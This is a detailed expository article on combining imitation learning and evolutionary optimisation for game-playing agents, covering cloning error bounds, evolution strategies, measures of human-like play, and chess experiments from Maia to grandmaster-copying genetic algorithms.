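# Combining imitation learning with evolutionary optimisation in game AI

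## Cloning a player and evolving a player

Imitation learning and evolutionary optimisation are two ways of producing a program that plays a game. In imitation learning, a designer records someone who can already play and fits a program to the recording. In evolutionary optimisation, the designer chooses how to score programs, generates many variants of one, and repeatedly keeps and varies those that score well. People who combine the two usually want a program that plays well and recognisably like the player it copied. These goals can conflict, because a change that raises the score may also remove a habit the designer wanted to keep.

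Both methods train a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state, which is usually a neural network. A *state* is the situation in the game at one moment, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard or the image on the screen of a racing game. An *action* is what the player does next, such as making a move, setting a steering angle or holding down a set of buttons. The policy is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of play, stored as a sequence of state-action pairs, and the *demonstrator* is the human or program that produced it. For instance, *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (Justesen, González Duque et al., 2019) uses 7,777 recorded human games of the strategy game StarCraft II.

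### Copying a player

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the recording as an ordinary classification problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label. Given $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

the mean negative log-probability of the actions the demonstrator took. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the loss punishes confident disagreement heavily. The policy that comes out is a *clone*.

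Behavioural cloning does not need the game to run during training, which is a large practical advantage. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, trained clones for twelve video games from screen images and key presses alone. For each of the six modern games, the only data was half an hour of play from each of two people. The clones learned the basic rules and dynamics of the games but could not match the human players' scores.

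In that experiment, the training loss kept falling until the end of training, but the clones' game scores stopped improving significantly after the first 10 to 50 per cent of it. So a clone can keep getting better at predicting the demonstrator without getting better at the game.

Part of the reason is that the loss gives every recorded pair the same weight. Failing to predict a jump at the edge of a pit is penalised as heavily as failing to predict a hop on flat ground, although only the missed jump ends the run. The labels are also flawed. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that a human reacts to a surprise a split second late, so the recording can attach the reaction to the wrong frame. If the data come from many people, the result is usually what Justesen and colleagues describe as a single "average" policy, which may not be how any of those people played.

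### How small errors compound

A deeper problem is that $L(\theta)$ averages over states the demonstrator reached, but when the clone plays, its own actions determine which states come next.

Suppose the clone disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured on the demonstrator's states. Over a game of $T$ steps one would hope for about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But the first mistake may lead to a state unlike anything in the recording, where the clone has no particular reason to act sensibly, and the next action may make matters worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In the form in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result, it reads

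$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total cost the clone can expect over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The theorem assumes that the cost of any single step lies between 0 and 1, and that $\epsilon$ is the expected rate of disagreement on the demonstrator's own distribution of states, or an upper bound on that rate. The cloning loss qualifies as such a bound, because $-\log p$ is never smaller than $1-p$ (again provided that one measures it on the demonstrator's whole distribution of states, and not just on the training sample).

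Until its first disagreement with the demonstrator, the clone is in the same states as the demonstrator would be, so the chance that the first disagreement falls on a given step is at most the error rate at that step. These rates add up to $T\epsilon$ over the whole game. In the worst case, every step after the disagreement has the full cost of 1. At most $T$ steps remain, so the bound is $T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon$.

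With an error rate of one in a thousand and a game of 100 steps, the hoped-for number of mistakes is 0.1 and the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the game doubles the hoped-for number to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40.

This bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that it is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$, but in many games it grows more slowly. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, a measure of how long the consequences of one mistake can last, instead of the literal number of decisions. In a long game where a mistake stops mattering after five moves, the relevant $T$ is closer to five.

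Ross and colleagues, for example, had a human steer a kart round a track in Super Tux Kart, an open-source game similar to Mario Kart, and trained a linear policy to map the screen image to a steering angle five times a second. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls, and the game then puts it back in the middle. Because the human drove well, the recording contained almost nothing about what to do near the edge. The clone made a small steering error, drifted towards the edge, saw images unlike its training data, steered worse, and fell.

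Collecting more laps did not help, because the laps were all much alike. Bagnell reports about three or four failures per lap, regardless of the amount of data. He also rules out other explanations. A linear policy was adequate for the task, and the error on held-out recordings was close to the error on the training recordings, so the clone was sound by the usual standards of supervised learning.

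The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it was never pressed against one. The clone sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). In each round, the current policy plays, the demonstrator labels each state the policy reaches with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. However, DAgger needs a demonstrator available to label new states, so an archive of old games is not enough. It also still trains the policy to agree with the demonstrator, however well or badly the demonstrator plays.

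### Evolving a player

An evolutionary algorithm needs no demonstrator. Using one to evolve neural networks is called *neuroevolution*, and *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) surveys its use in board games, racing games, shooters and other genres. For example, a population might consist of 100 networks for driving a kart, each stored as a list of weights.

1. Evaluate. Each network drives for a minute, and the algorithm records a *fitness*, here the distance covered. The *fitness function* is whatever rule produces that number.
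2. Select. Networks with higher fitness get a better chance of becoming parents, and the poorest ones drop out.
3. Recombine. The algorithm builds a child's list of weights out of two parents' lists, for example by taking each weight from one parent or the other at random. (Some algorithms skip this step.)
4. Mutate. It adds small random changes to the child's weights.

The children replace the discarded networks, and the next generation starts. According to Risi and Togelius, this cycle typically repeats hundreds or thousands of times. For the imaginary karts, 1,000 generations would take 100,000 one-minute drives, or about 69 days of game time, though many drives can run in parallel.

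*Evolution strategies*, in the version that OpenAI researchers made popular, drop the breeding of individuals and move a single set of weights. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, draw $n$ random vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from a normal distribution, add each one (scaled by a small number $\sigma$) to the current weights $\theta_t$, and let each perturbed policy play an episode. Call the resulting scores $F_1, \dots, F_n$. The update is

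$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, z_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is an average of the random perturbations, weighted by fitness. For a single weight with $\sigma = 0.1$, suppose that a perturbation of $+1$ scores 12 and the mirror-image perturbation of $-1$ scores 8. The sum is $12 - 8 = 4$, dividing by $n\sigma = 0.2$ gives 20, and the weight moves up by $20\alpha$. Had the two scores been equal, it would have stayed where it was.

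In expectation, this step follows the gradient of the score averaged over nearby settings of the weights. Computing it takes only the final score from each episode and does not require labelled actions or gradients through the game or the network. The method therefore complements cloning, which learns from labelled actions without using a score.

Evolution strategies need perturbations that change how the network plays. Salimans and colleagues found that on some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. If all the variants fail in the same way, their scores give no information about which way to adjust the network. They fixed this by changing how the network normalises its inputs, so that it responded more strongly to small differences in the image. Starting from a clone could plausibly also avoid the problem, since slightly changed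 versions of a policy that already plays passably should include some that play better and some that play worse.

### What each method lacks

The cloning loss does not reward the clone for winning. Copying a demonstrator's weakness lowers the loss, and the loss does not change if the clone falls into a pit that the demonstrator always avoided.

Evolution from random weights has two different problems, and the more familiar one is that it is slow. In the 2017 experiments, evolution strategies needed between 3 and 10 times as much game data to match A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on most Atari games, although each unit of data took about a third as much computation to process. The textbook chapter *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes the same slowness as an observer sees it. In NERO, a game in which the player trains a team of battle robots through neuroevolution, the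 robots need many iterations of trial and error even to learn to go round a wall without getting stuck, although the player can see the solution all along.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same update as Salimans and colleagues, but builds each perturbation from two thin matrices so that a graphics processor can evaluate a great many at once. It reports populations of over a million, compared with at most 1,440 for Salimans and colleagues. The largest population was used to train a language model on text, where scoring a candidate takes one pass over a small batch of data. Scoring a candidate in a game means playing the game, and if an episode takes a minute to simulate, every member of the population needs that minute of simulation. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain carries over to a slow game.

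Faster hardware does not solve the other problem, which is that evolution selects policies by score, regardless of style. If two policies get the same score, the algorithm treats them as equal, even when a human would find one natural and the other bizarre. In NERO, robots sometimes evolved to run backwards, which looks odd but scores well because a retreating robot keeps its gun pointed at its pursuer. Salimans and colleagues saw simulated humanoids learn to walk sideways and backwards, because those gaits also earned the reward. Neither result is a malfunction, since nothing in the fitness function specified ordinary-looking movement.

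### Three ways to combine them

In the simplest arrangement, the designer first trains a clone, then uses its weights as the starting point for an evolutionary algorithm that selects for *task fitness*, a measure of success in the game such as points or games won. Chess programs that learned to reproduce grandmasters' moves before competing with one another followed this order. AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the systems that beat professional players at Go and StarCraft, also started with cloning but used gradient-based reinforcement learning instead of evolution for the second stage. In the basic version of this design, the demonstrations have no further influence once evolution begins.

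Cloning can also take place within each generation, so that candidates continue to receive supervised training on the demonstrations while evolution selects among them. *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes how this works in NERO. The player takes control of a robot and drives it round the wall, and supervised training then teaches the network to reproduce the path, first one segment, then two, and so on to the end. The algorithm writes the changed weights back into the network's stored list, and its offspring inherit them. This kind of inheritance, which Lamarck wrongly proposed for animals, is easy to implement. Experiments on the strategy game Legion II also use this approach. The demonstrations influence the networks for as long as the supervised training continues, and selection may favour different behaviour.

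The remaining approach uses resemblance to the demonstrator as the fitness function. The algorithm lets each candidate play, measures how closely its play matches the demonstrator's, and selects on that score, its *resemblance fitness*. This requires no supervised training. Risi and Togelius mention that fitness is occasionally based on human playing style, and a study of Super Mario Bros. players tested the idea directly. Because candidates play for themselves during evaluation, the comparison can include states that the demonstrator never reached, which the cloning loss leaves out. However, the designer has to define a numerical measure of how similar the play is.

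## What it means to play like the demonstrator

Resemblance fitness and any claim that a policy has kept or lost its demonstrator's style both require a numerical measure of similarity. The right measure depends on what the designer wants to copy. A program can play like one particular person, with that person's favourite openings and bad habits, or just enough like a human that a spectator would not suspect a machine. Neither is the same as playing well. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, makes a similar distinction about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, noting that people sometimes behave unintelligently and that some intelligent behaviour, such as doing difficult sums quickly and correctly, is inhuman.

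Measures of resemblance differ in which of these they track, and two of them can rank the same pair of programs in opposite order.

### Agreement on single decisions

*Action agreement* is the share of recorded states in which a policy picks the same action as the demonstrator. Chess researchers call it move-matching accuracy. It takes little computation because the policy doesn't have to play any games. But like the cloning loss, it covers only states that the demonstrator reached, so a clone that gets stuck against a wall can still have a high score.

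Action agreement also penalises differences that do not matter. Bryant and Miikkulainen (2007), in *Acquiring Visibly Intelligent Behavior with Example-Guided Neuroevolution*, recorded a human playing Legion II, a game in which Roman legions defend cities and farms against barbarians on a hexagonal grid. A legion moving diagonally across the grid must zig-zag, and starting left is as good as starting right. The player had no reason to prefer either, so a network could not learn which to expect. Networks trained on the recordings disagreed with 15 to 20 per cent of the player's moves in a fresh game, whatever the training method, and Bryant and Miikkulainen attribute this to arbitrary choices of this kind.

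Scoring a policy by how often it agrees with the demonstrator's recorded choices can also favour the worse imitation. Suppose a demonstrator turns left at a fork 60 per cent of the time, at random. A policy that always turns left agrees with 60 per cent of the recorded choices. A policy that randomises in the same proportions as the demonstrator is a better imitation, but it agrees with only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ per cent of them.

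*Perplexity*, the exponential of the cloning loss, corrects this. The randomising policy has a perplexity of about 1.96, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The policy that always turns left has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something the demonstrator did. But perplexity requires meaningful probabilities, which a program that chooses its moves by searching ahead may not produce.

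### Whole runs, scores and rules

The alternative is to let the program play and compare complete runs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, use two distances for this. *Dynamic time warping* lines up two runs in order, lets either one wait while the other catches up, and adds up the distances between paired points. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between point $i$ of one run and point $j$ of the other, the cost of the cheapest alignment up to that pair is

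$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Waiting adds nothing to the distance as long as the paired points coincide. If the points record only position, a bot can freeze in front of a door for ten seconds and then follow the human's route exactly, and the distance between their paths will still be zero.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures the least total movement needed to turn one collection of visited states into another, ignoring the order of the visits. A kart that drives the whole circuit backwards passes through the same positions as one that drives it forwards, so the distance between them is zero. Dynamic time warping would detect the difference because it compares the states in order.

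Human runs also differ from one another, so a raw distance means little. Guo and colleagues rescale it to

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{human}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}}},$$

where $d_{\text{human}}$ is the typical distance between two human runs and $d_{\text{random}}$ is the distance of a random agent from the humans. An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the humans as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no closer than random play.

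*Similarity of game score* is a much coarser measure. In Legion II, the human followed one of two doctrines. The first kept a legion guarding a city inside it, and the second let the legion go one cell out. Bryant and Miikkulainen counted a network as successful if it suffered about as much pillage as the human had under the same doctrine, so doing better than the human was not a success. Networks evolved for score alone, without any demonstrations, scored between the human's two results but disagreed with about half of the recorded moves, so someone who looked only at the score could have mistaken them for the human.

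Because the experimenters had written the doctrines themselves, they could also measure *rule conformity*. They counted how often a guard strayed too far, and how often it ended a turn with a barbarian at least as near to the city as the guard was. Networks trained only by supervised learning scored slightly higher on action agreement for one aspect of the behaviour, but networks that combined evolution with training on the demonstrations came to follow the rules faster in five of six tests. Bryant and Miikkulainen trust the rule-based measures more, but they admit that seeing why takes detailed knowledge of the game.

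Counts of rule violations can also miss departures from a doctrine. The University of Texas at Austin's *Adaptive Teams of Agents* page describes a team evolved for score whose guards step mindlessly in and out of their cities when no barbarians are near. The second doctrine told guards to stay at home when no barbarian was close, but steps of one cell would break neither its distance limit nor the safety rule, so neither count would record a violation.

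### Tactics and strategy

Players may care about which treasure they take next but hardly at all about the exact steps towards it. In *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2016) therefore used two measures in addition to action agreement for MiniDungeons, a small game of monsters, potions and treasures on a 12-by-12 grid.

To measure *tactical agreement*, the experimenters recreate the game at each point where the human had just reached a monster, potion, treasure or exit, and let the agent play until it reaches another. The agent gets a point if the human went to the same one next. The score is the share of points won. Since the agent has as many steps as it needs, it can wander aimlessly and still get full marks.

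*Strategic agreement* compares an agent with a human on five quantities over a whole level: monsters fought, treasures collected, actions taken, whether the player reached the exit and whether the player survived. Each difference is divided by a maximum (or, for the number of actions, by the human's own number), and the score is one minus the average. An agent that kills five of eight monsters where the human killed three, takes 10 per cent more actions and otherwise matches the human still gets a high score, $1 - (0.25 + 0.10)/5 = 0.93$. One agent scored a perfect 1.00 by a route quite unlike the human's.

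### Strength and resemblance in chess

Chess provides the most evidence that playing well and playing like a human are different goals. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks each trained to predict the moves of online players within one band of Elo chess ratings. The networks matched between 46 and just over 52 per cent of human moves. Stockfish and Leela are much stronger programs at full strength, but no version the researchers tested matched more than 46 per cent of moves by players of any level.

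The least accurate pairing within the family was a network trained on players rated 1900 and tested on players rated 1100, also at 46 per cent. Training on stronger players therefore made the network worse at imitating weaker ones. Tree search, which looks at the consequences of a move before choosing it, is crucial to the strength of programs like Leela, but adding it tended to lower Maia's accuracy.

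Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), replaced the family with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the training objective as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included. A researcher can change the rating without changing the position or the network's weights. At a low rating, an accurate prediction may well be a blunder.

The best like-for-like figures come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Maia-3. The paper tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast online games and compared it with earlier results on the same positions. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

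| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The two Allie rows show that search does not have to make a model play less like its demonstrators. The models from the GPT-3.5 row down also receive the preceding moves as input, unlike the first two, and Monroe and colleagues found that this history helped Maia-3 substantially.

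*Otter* (2026) reports 57.09 per cent for players rated 2000 or more, against a published 53.87 per cent for Maia-2. *Otter* used slower games and different positions from Maia-3, so their figures cannot be compared directly. It also reports top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the human's move is among the model's five most likely moves.

The useful range of move-matching accuracy is narrower than 0 to 100 per cent. An engine built to win can match 46 per cent of human moves, presumably because many positions have one obvious move. The best model of human play reaches 57 per cent, though on a different set of positions. No model could reach 100 per cent, because people do not always play the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and all positions after a player first had less than 30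 seconds left. This makes the test cleaner, but a player's habits may also show in openings and time trouble.

Monroe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The network added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. That conclusion is fair as a claim about network design. But the strong and human-like networks have different weights and learned from different games, so the work did not produce a single policy that is best at both.

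### Imitating one particular player

Maia imitates a population of players rather than an individual. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one person's games raises move matching by 4 to 5 percentage points but requires at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general model is often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs only about 20 games because it starts from a model of similar players. Other researchers have reliably identified players from a few of their games, so individual style is detectable. But it contributes little to action agreement, most of which comes from moves that many players of the same strength would make.

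Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried a different measure on 16 chess champions. They compressed the board before and after each move into a point on a plane, divided the plane into a 15-by-15 grid and counted how many moves fell into each cell. They then compared the player's distribution $P$ with the program's distribution $Q$ by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*,

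$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

When tree search was added to a version of Maia-2 tuned to each champion, action agreement fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but average divergence also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101, indicating a closer resemblance. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that move accuracy is a poor measure of style, though they warn that the search and the compression may simply have smoothed the distributions.

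The warning deserves to be taken seriously, because a program can put roughly the right number of moves into each of 225 cells while choosing a different move from the champion three times out of four. A difference of 0.101 is also not very small. The two most similar champions differed by that much, while two samples of the same champion's games never differed by more than 0.069.

### Asking people

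The survey *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) finds that the usual way to assess believability in games is some version of the Turing test. The BotPrize contest used one for a shooter, and a study of Super Mario Bros. used 67 spectators as judges.

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues accept well-designed tests of this kind as strong evidence of what people find human-like, but object that every new version of an agent needs new judgements. In an evolutionary run, people would have to judge every candidate in every generation. They therefore trained neural networks to replace the judges by estimating the probability that a human produced a given sample of movement through a game. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) notes that this work found proficiency alone was not enough to make movement human-like. However,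 an evolutionary algorithm that selected on the network's output could produce candidates that exploit the network's errors.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of human assessments of navigation videos. The judges could not reliably tell the new agent from a person, but they could reliably tell the baseline agents from one. The strength of the new agent's result depends on the number of judgements, since a small sample can miss a real difference.

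Guo and colleagues give more detailed figures, though for a simulated robot hand rather than a game. They showed 19 evaluators pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was the human. Evaluators picked the clone in 24 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and picked an agent trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning equally often. But the clone completed only 11 per cent of its tasks on average, while the reinforcement learning agent completed 68 per cent. The latter opened a door in 96 per cent of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, which several evaluators found unnatural.

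The most convincing agent won 39 per cent of its direct comparisons with humans. It used the same learning algorithm but could choose only among short action sequences distilled from the demonstrations. Each percentage is based on 76 judgements and has a standard error of about five points, so the agent's lead over the clone is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Humans won the other 61 per cent of the comparisons, so "indistinguishable" would be too strong.

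Judges who have never met the demonstrator can only say whether play looks human. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point about text chat, where judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70 per cent of the time when it played a persona. A fictional character can pass that test without resembling any particular person. *CogniPlay* (2025), a work in progress on board games, proposes asking people to rate specific qualities, such as aggressiveness or the use of traps, against a human baseline. That would come closer to measuring style, if the raters know the game well enough.

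### Clones and reinforcement learning in Doom 2

A comparison by engineers at Sony shows how much our judgement of whether an agent plays like its demonstrators can depend on which part of its behaviour we measure. In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) recorded ten people playing 41 matches of the shooter Doom 2, about 541,000 frames. They trained clones on these recordings and separately trained four policies with gradient-based reinforcement learning, using 2.5 billion frames for each.

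The reinforcement-trained agent spent its time in much the same places as the best humans, heading for the centre and taking cover behind the pillars. But it turned its view quickly when aiming, while people mostly held theirs still or turned it slowly. The Wasserstein distance from the humans' distribution of turning speeds was 0.141 for this agent and 0.021 for the clone. The two agents were much closer to each other on angular acceleration, with distances of 0.024 and 0.018.

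Some of the difference in turning speed comes from the controls. The reinforcement-trained agent had to choose from a fixed set of speeds and often chose the maximum. Spick and colleagues did not use human judges, so their measurements do not establish whether a spectator would have noticed the difference.

Clones of individual players kept some of the differences between those players. One player avoided the dangerous centre of the map, and so did the clone, which died an average of 7.6 times in its test games, compared with 10.9 for the clone of a more aggressive player. The evidence that the clones moved like their players comes from comparing maps by eye, but unlike the comparison of turning speeds, it bears on whether a clone plays like a particular person.

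Spick and colleagues chose their best clone by how it played rather than by its prediction error on held-out recordings, because "incorrect" predictions often still dealt with the situation. Every 250 passes through the training data, they had the current network play ten one-minute games and judged it mainly by the damage it did to opponents. Even their clone had therefore been mildly selected for task fitness.

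## Starting evolution from a cloned player

The sequential hybrid produces a clone first and then evolves it for task fitness. David, van den Herik and colleagues did this for chess in *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (2009; online copy 2017). They evolved programs to pick the same moves as grandmasters, then made the best of these play one another and bred from the winners.

### Copying grandmasters' moves

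The program combines tree search with an *evaluation function*, which gives a score to each position where the search stops. The evaluation function adds up bonuses and penalties, so it has roughly the form

$$V_w(s) = \sum_j w_j f_j(s),$$

where $f_j(s)$ measures some feature of the position $s$, such as the number of doubled pawns, and $w_j$ is the weight given to that feature. The program had 35 of these weights, covering the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. They play the same part as a network's weights, although there is no neural network here.

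For the copying phase, David and colleagues picked one random position from each of 10,000 games by grandmasters rated above 2600. They used 5,000 positions for training and the rest for testing. In every position, the player to move went on to win, so the demonstrations were already selected for success.

To choose a move, a candidate tried each legal move, evaluated the position that resulted and took the move with the highest score. This is a one-ply search (a ply is one move by one side). If $m(w)$ is the number of training positions in which the candidate chose the grandmaster's move, its fitness was

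$$F(w) = m(w)^2.$$

Squaring the number of matches makes selection stricter. Candidates became parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, so a candidate with 1,600 matches had a 14 per cent better chance than one with 1,500, compared with 7 per cent without the square.

This still counts as behavioural cloning, even though an evolutionary algorithm fitted the weights, because the fitness is based on action agreement and no candidate had to play a game. David and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because the weights depend on one another. Increasing three of them may make the program worse unless a fourth increases too, and a method that accepts only small improvements can get stuck in such cases.

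Each candidate was a string of 224 bits. A pawn's value was fixed at 100, the other four piece values shared 44 bits, and the remaining 30 weights had six bits each, enough for a whole number from 0 to 63. The algorithm started with 100 random strings and ran for 200 generations, which took about two hours.

The journal article *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the random strings matched about 800 of the 5,000 moves on average. Some matches were lucky guesses, and others were simple captures, which any positive set of piece values favours. In the original experiment, the best candidate after 200 generations matched 1,621 training moves, or 32.4 per cent. It matched 1,538 moves on the test positions, which the paper gives as 30.7 per cent, so it had not just memorised the training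 set.

David and colleagues then put the evolved weights into a program with a strong search and played 500 games against Crafty, a descendant of the program that won the world computer championship in 1983 and 1986. The score was 254.5 to 245.5. Luck alone could shift the score of a match that long by about ten points, so the two programs were roughly equal.

The researchers had measured how often a one-ply search chose the grandmasters' moves, but the program played this match with a deep search, which will often choose a different move even with identical weights. There is no figure for how often the full program agreed with the grandmasters.

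### Copying a program's scores

The work on grandmasters grew out of an easier problem. In a paper first presented in 2008, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2017), in *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, used a strong chess program called Falcon as the demonstrator, or "mentor". Falcon produces a numerical score for each position. If $S_{m,p}$ is the mentor's score for position $p$ and $S_{i,p}$ is the score from candidate $i$, the fitness over $N$ positions was

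$$F_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \left|S_{m,p} - S_{i,p}\right|.$$

A score gives the algorithm more information than a grandmaster's move does, because it shows how large an error is and not only whether there is one.

The run used 1,000 candidates over 300 generations and took 442 seconds. The best candidate's average error fell from more than 130 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) to 28, and was 30 on test positions. The copy's evaluation function had fewer than 40 parameters, compared with over 100 in Falcon's, but the copy lost their 300-game match by only 148.5 to 151.5.

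*Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (David, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2017), the extended version of the study, reports a longer match of 1,000 games, in which the copy beat Falcon by 544.5 to 455.5. This corresponds to an advantage of 31 ± 17 Elo points at 95 per cent confidence. The copy had become slightly stronger than its demonstrator, although it had not been selected for winning.

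David and colleagues suggest two reasons why the copy was stronger than Falcon. First, its smaller evaluation function runs faster, so the search can cover more positions in the same time. Second, Falcon looked two plies ahead before giving its scores, and the copy learned to produce similar scores without looking ahead, so its evaluation function contained some of the results of Falcon's search. The copy's greater strength therefore doesn't prove that it was optimised for strength.

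### Coevolution among ten clones

For the second phase of the grandmaster experiment, David and colleagues repeated the copying phase ten times from different random strings and kept the winner of each run. The ten winners were about equally strong but had different weights and somewhat different styles. They became the starting population for coevolution. In each generation, every program played four games against each of the others. A game lasted at most ten seconds, and fitness depended only on the results.

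After 50 generations, which took about 20 hours, the best program beat Crafty by 304.5 to 195.5, a lead of about 77 Elo points, compared with 6 before coevolution. It also played a 500-game match against the program from the copying phase. The printed score of 293 to 212 adds up to 505 games. The stated winning percentage of 58.6 implies 293 to 207, so the 212 is probably a misprint.

Earlier attempts to coevolve chess programs from random parameters had failed to produce strong players, largely because they needed too many games. If 100 candidates each play all the others once, a generation takes 4,950 games. At ten seconds a game, that is 825 minutes, and 100 generations would take 57 days. With ten candidates and four games per pairing, a generation takes only 180 games, or half an hour.

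A population of ten would probably be too small to discover the basics from scratch, such as that a queen is worth more than a pawn. The clones already had sensible values, so coevolution only needed to refine them. Their games were probably also more informative, because gross blunders are likely to decide a game between two random programs, whether the penalty for an isolated pawn is 8 points or 12.

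This explanation is plausible, but David and colleagues did not test it by running the same small coevolution from random weights. Their evidence comes from earlier attempts, which suggest that a competent starting point matters more than how the designer obtains it. The 2014 article describes how Fogel and colleagues improved an existing chess program through coevolution, starting from sensible piece values without copying anyone's moves. The evolved program scored 3 wins, 11 draws and 10 losses against the commercial program Fritz 8. In checkers, a much simpler game, Chellapilla and Fogel coevolved an expert-level player without using human expertise.

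### What happened to the grandmasters' style

The 2009 paper gives no figure for action agreement after coevolution. The program might still have matched 30 per cent of the grandmasters' moves, or far fewer. The researchers could easily have measured this, because they could check about a thousand positions per second and already had 5,000 test positions. But they wanted a strong program, and the match results were enough to judge its strength.

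In the journal version, David and colleagues also evolved 18 settings that control the search, selecting for how quickly a program solved 879 tactical problems. The final program then won by 180 to 120 against one with the same search settings but the evaluation weights from before coevolution. This result isolates the effect of coevolution on playing strength, but David and colleagues again report no comparison with the grandmasters' moves.

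The article offers some indirect evidence about style. It lists the evolved piece values, averaged over ten runs, which are unusually high relative to a pawn. The mentor experiment evolved the same list of weights, so its values can be compared directly with these.

| Piece | Usual value in pawns | Copied from Falcon's scores | Evolved from grandmasters' moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
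| Bishop | 3 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Queen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.1 |

David and colleagues conclude that the program learned from the grandmasters to sacrifice pawns for a better position. They add that the final program often does so. If they are right, at least one copied habit survived coevolution.

However, they do not count the sacrifices or compare them with the grandmasters'. It is also unclear whether the published piece values come from before or after coevolution. The low value of a pawn might be a side effect of the one-ply search. A program that does not search the opponent's replies tends to take defended pawns, which grandmasters usually leave alone, and giving pawns less weight would reduce that error.

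The copying phase also did not capture any individual's style. The 2008 paper had raised the possibility of a program that "plays like Kasparov" after learning from his games. David and colleagues later used games by a specific grandmaster for each run, but preliminary tests showed no improvement. They concluded that one-ply searches can copy only a "generic" grandmaster style. The evaluation function, which had just 35 weights, may also have been too simple to represent the differences between two grandmasters.

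### Choices at the hand-over

A designer who starts evolution from cloned players must decide how many clones to use, how much to vary them and when to stop the copying. These choices affect how much copied behaviour remains when selection for task fitness begins.

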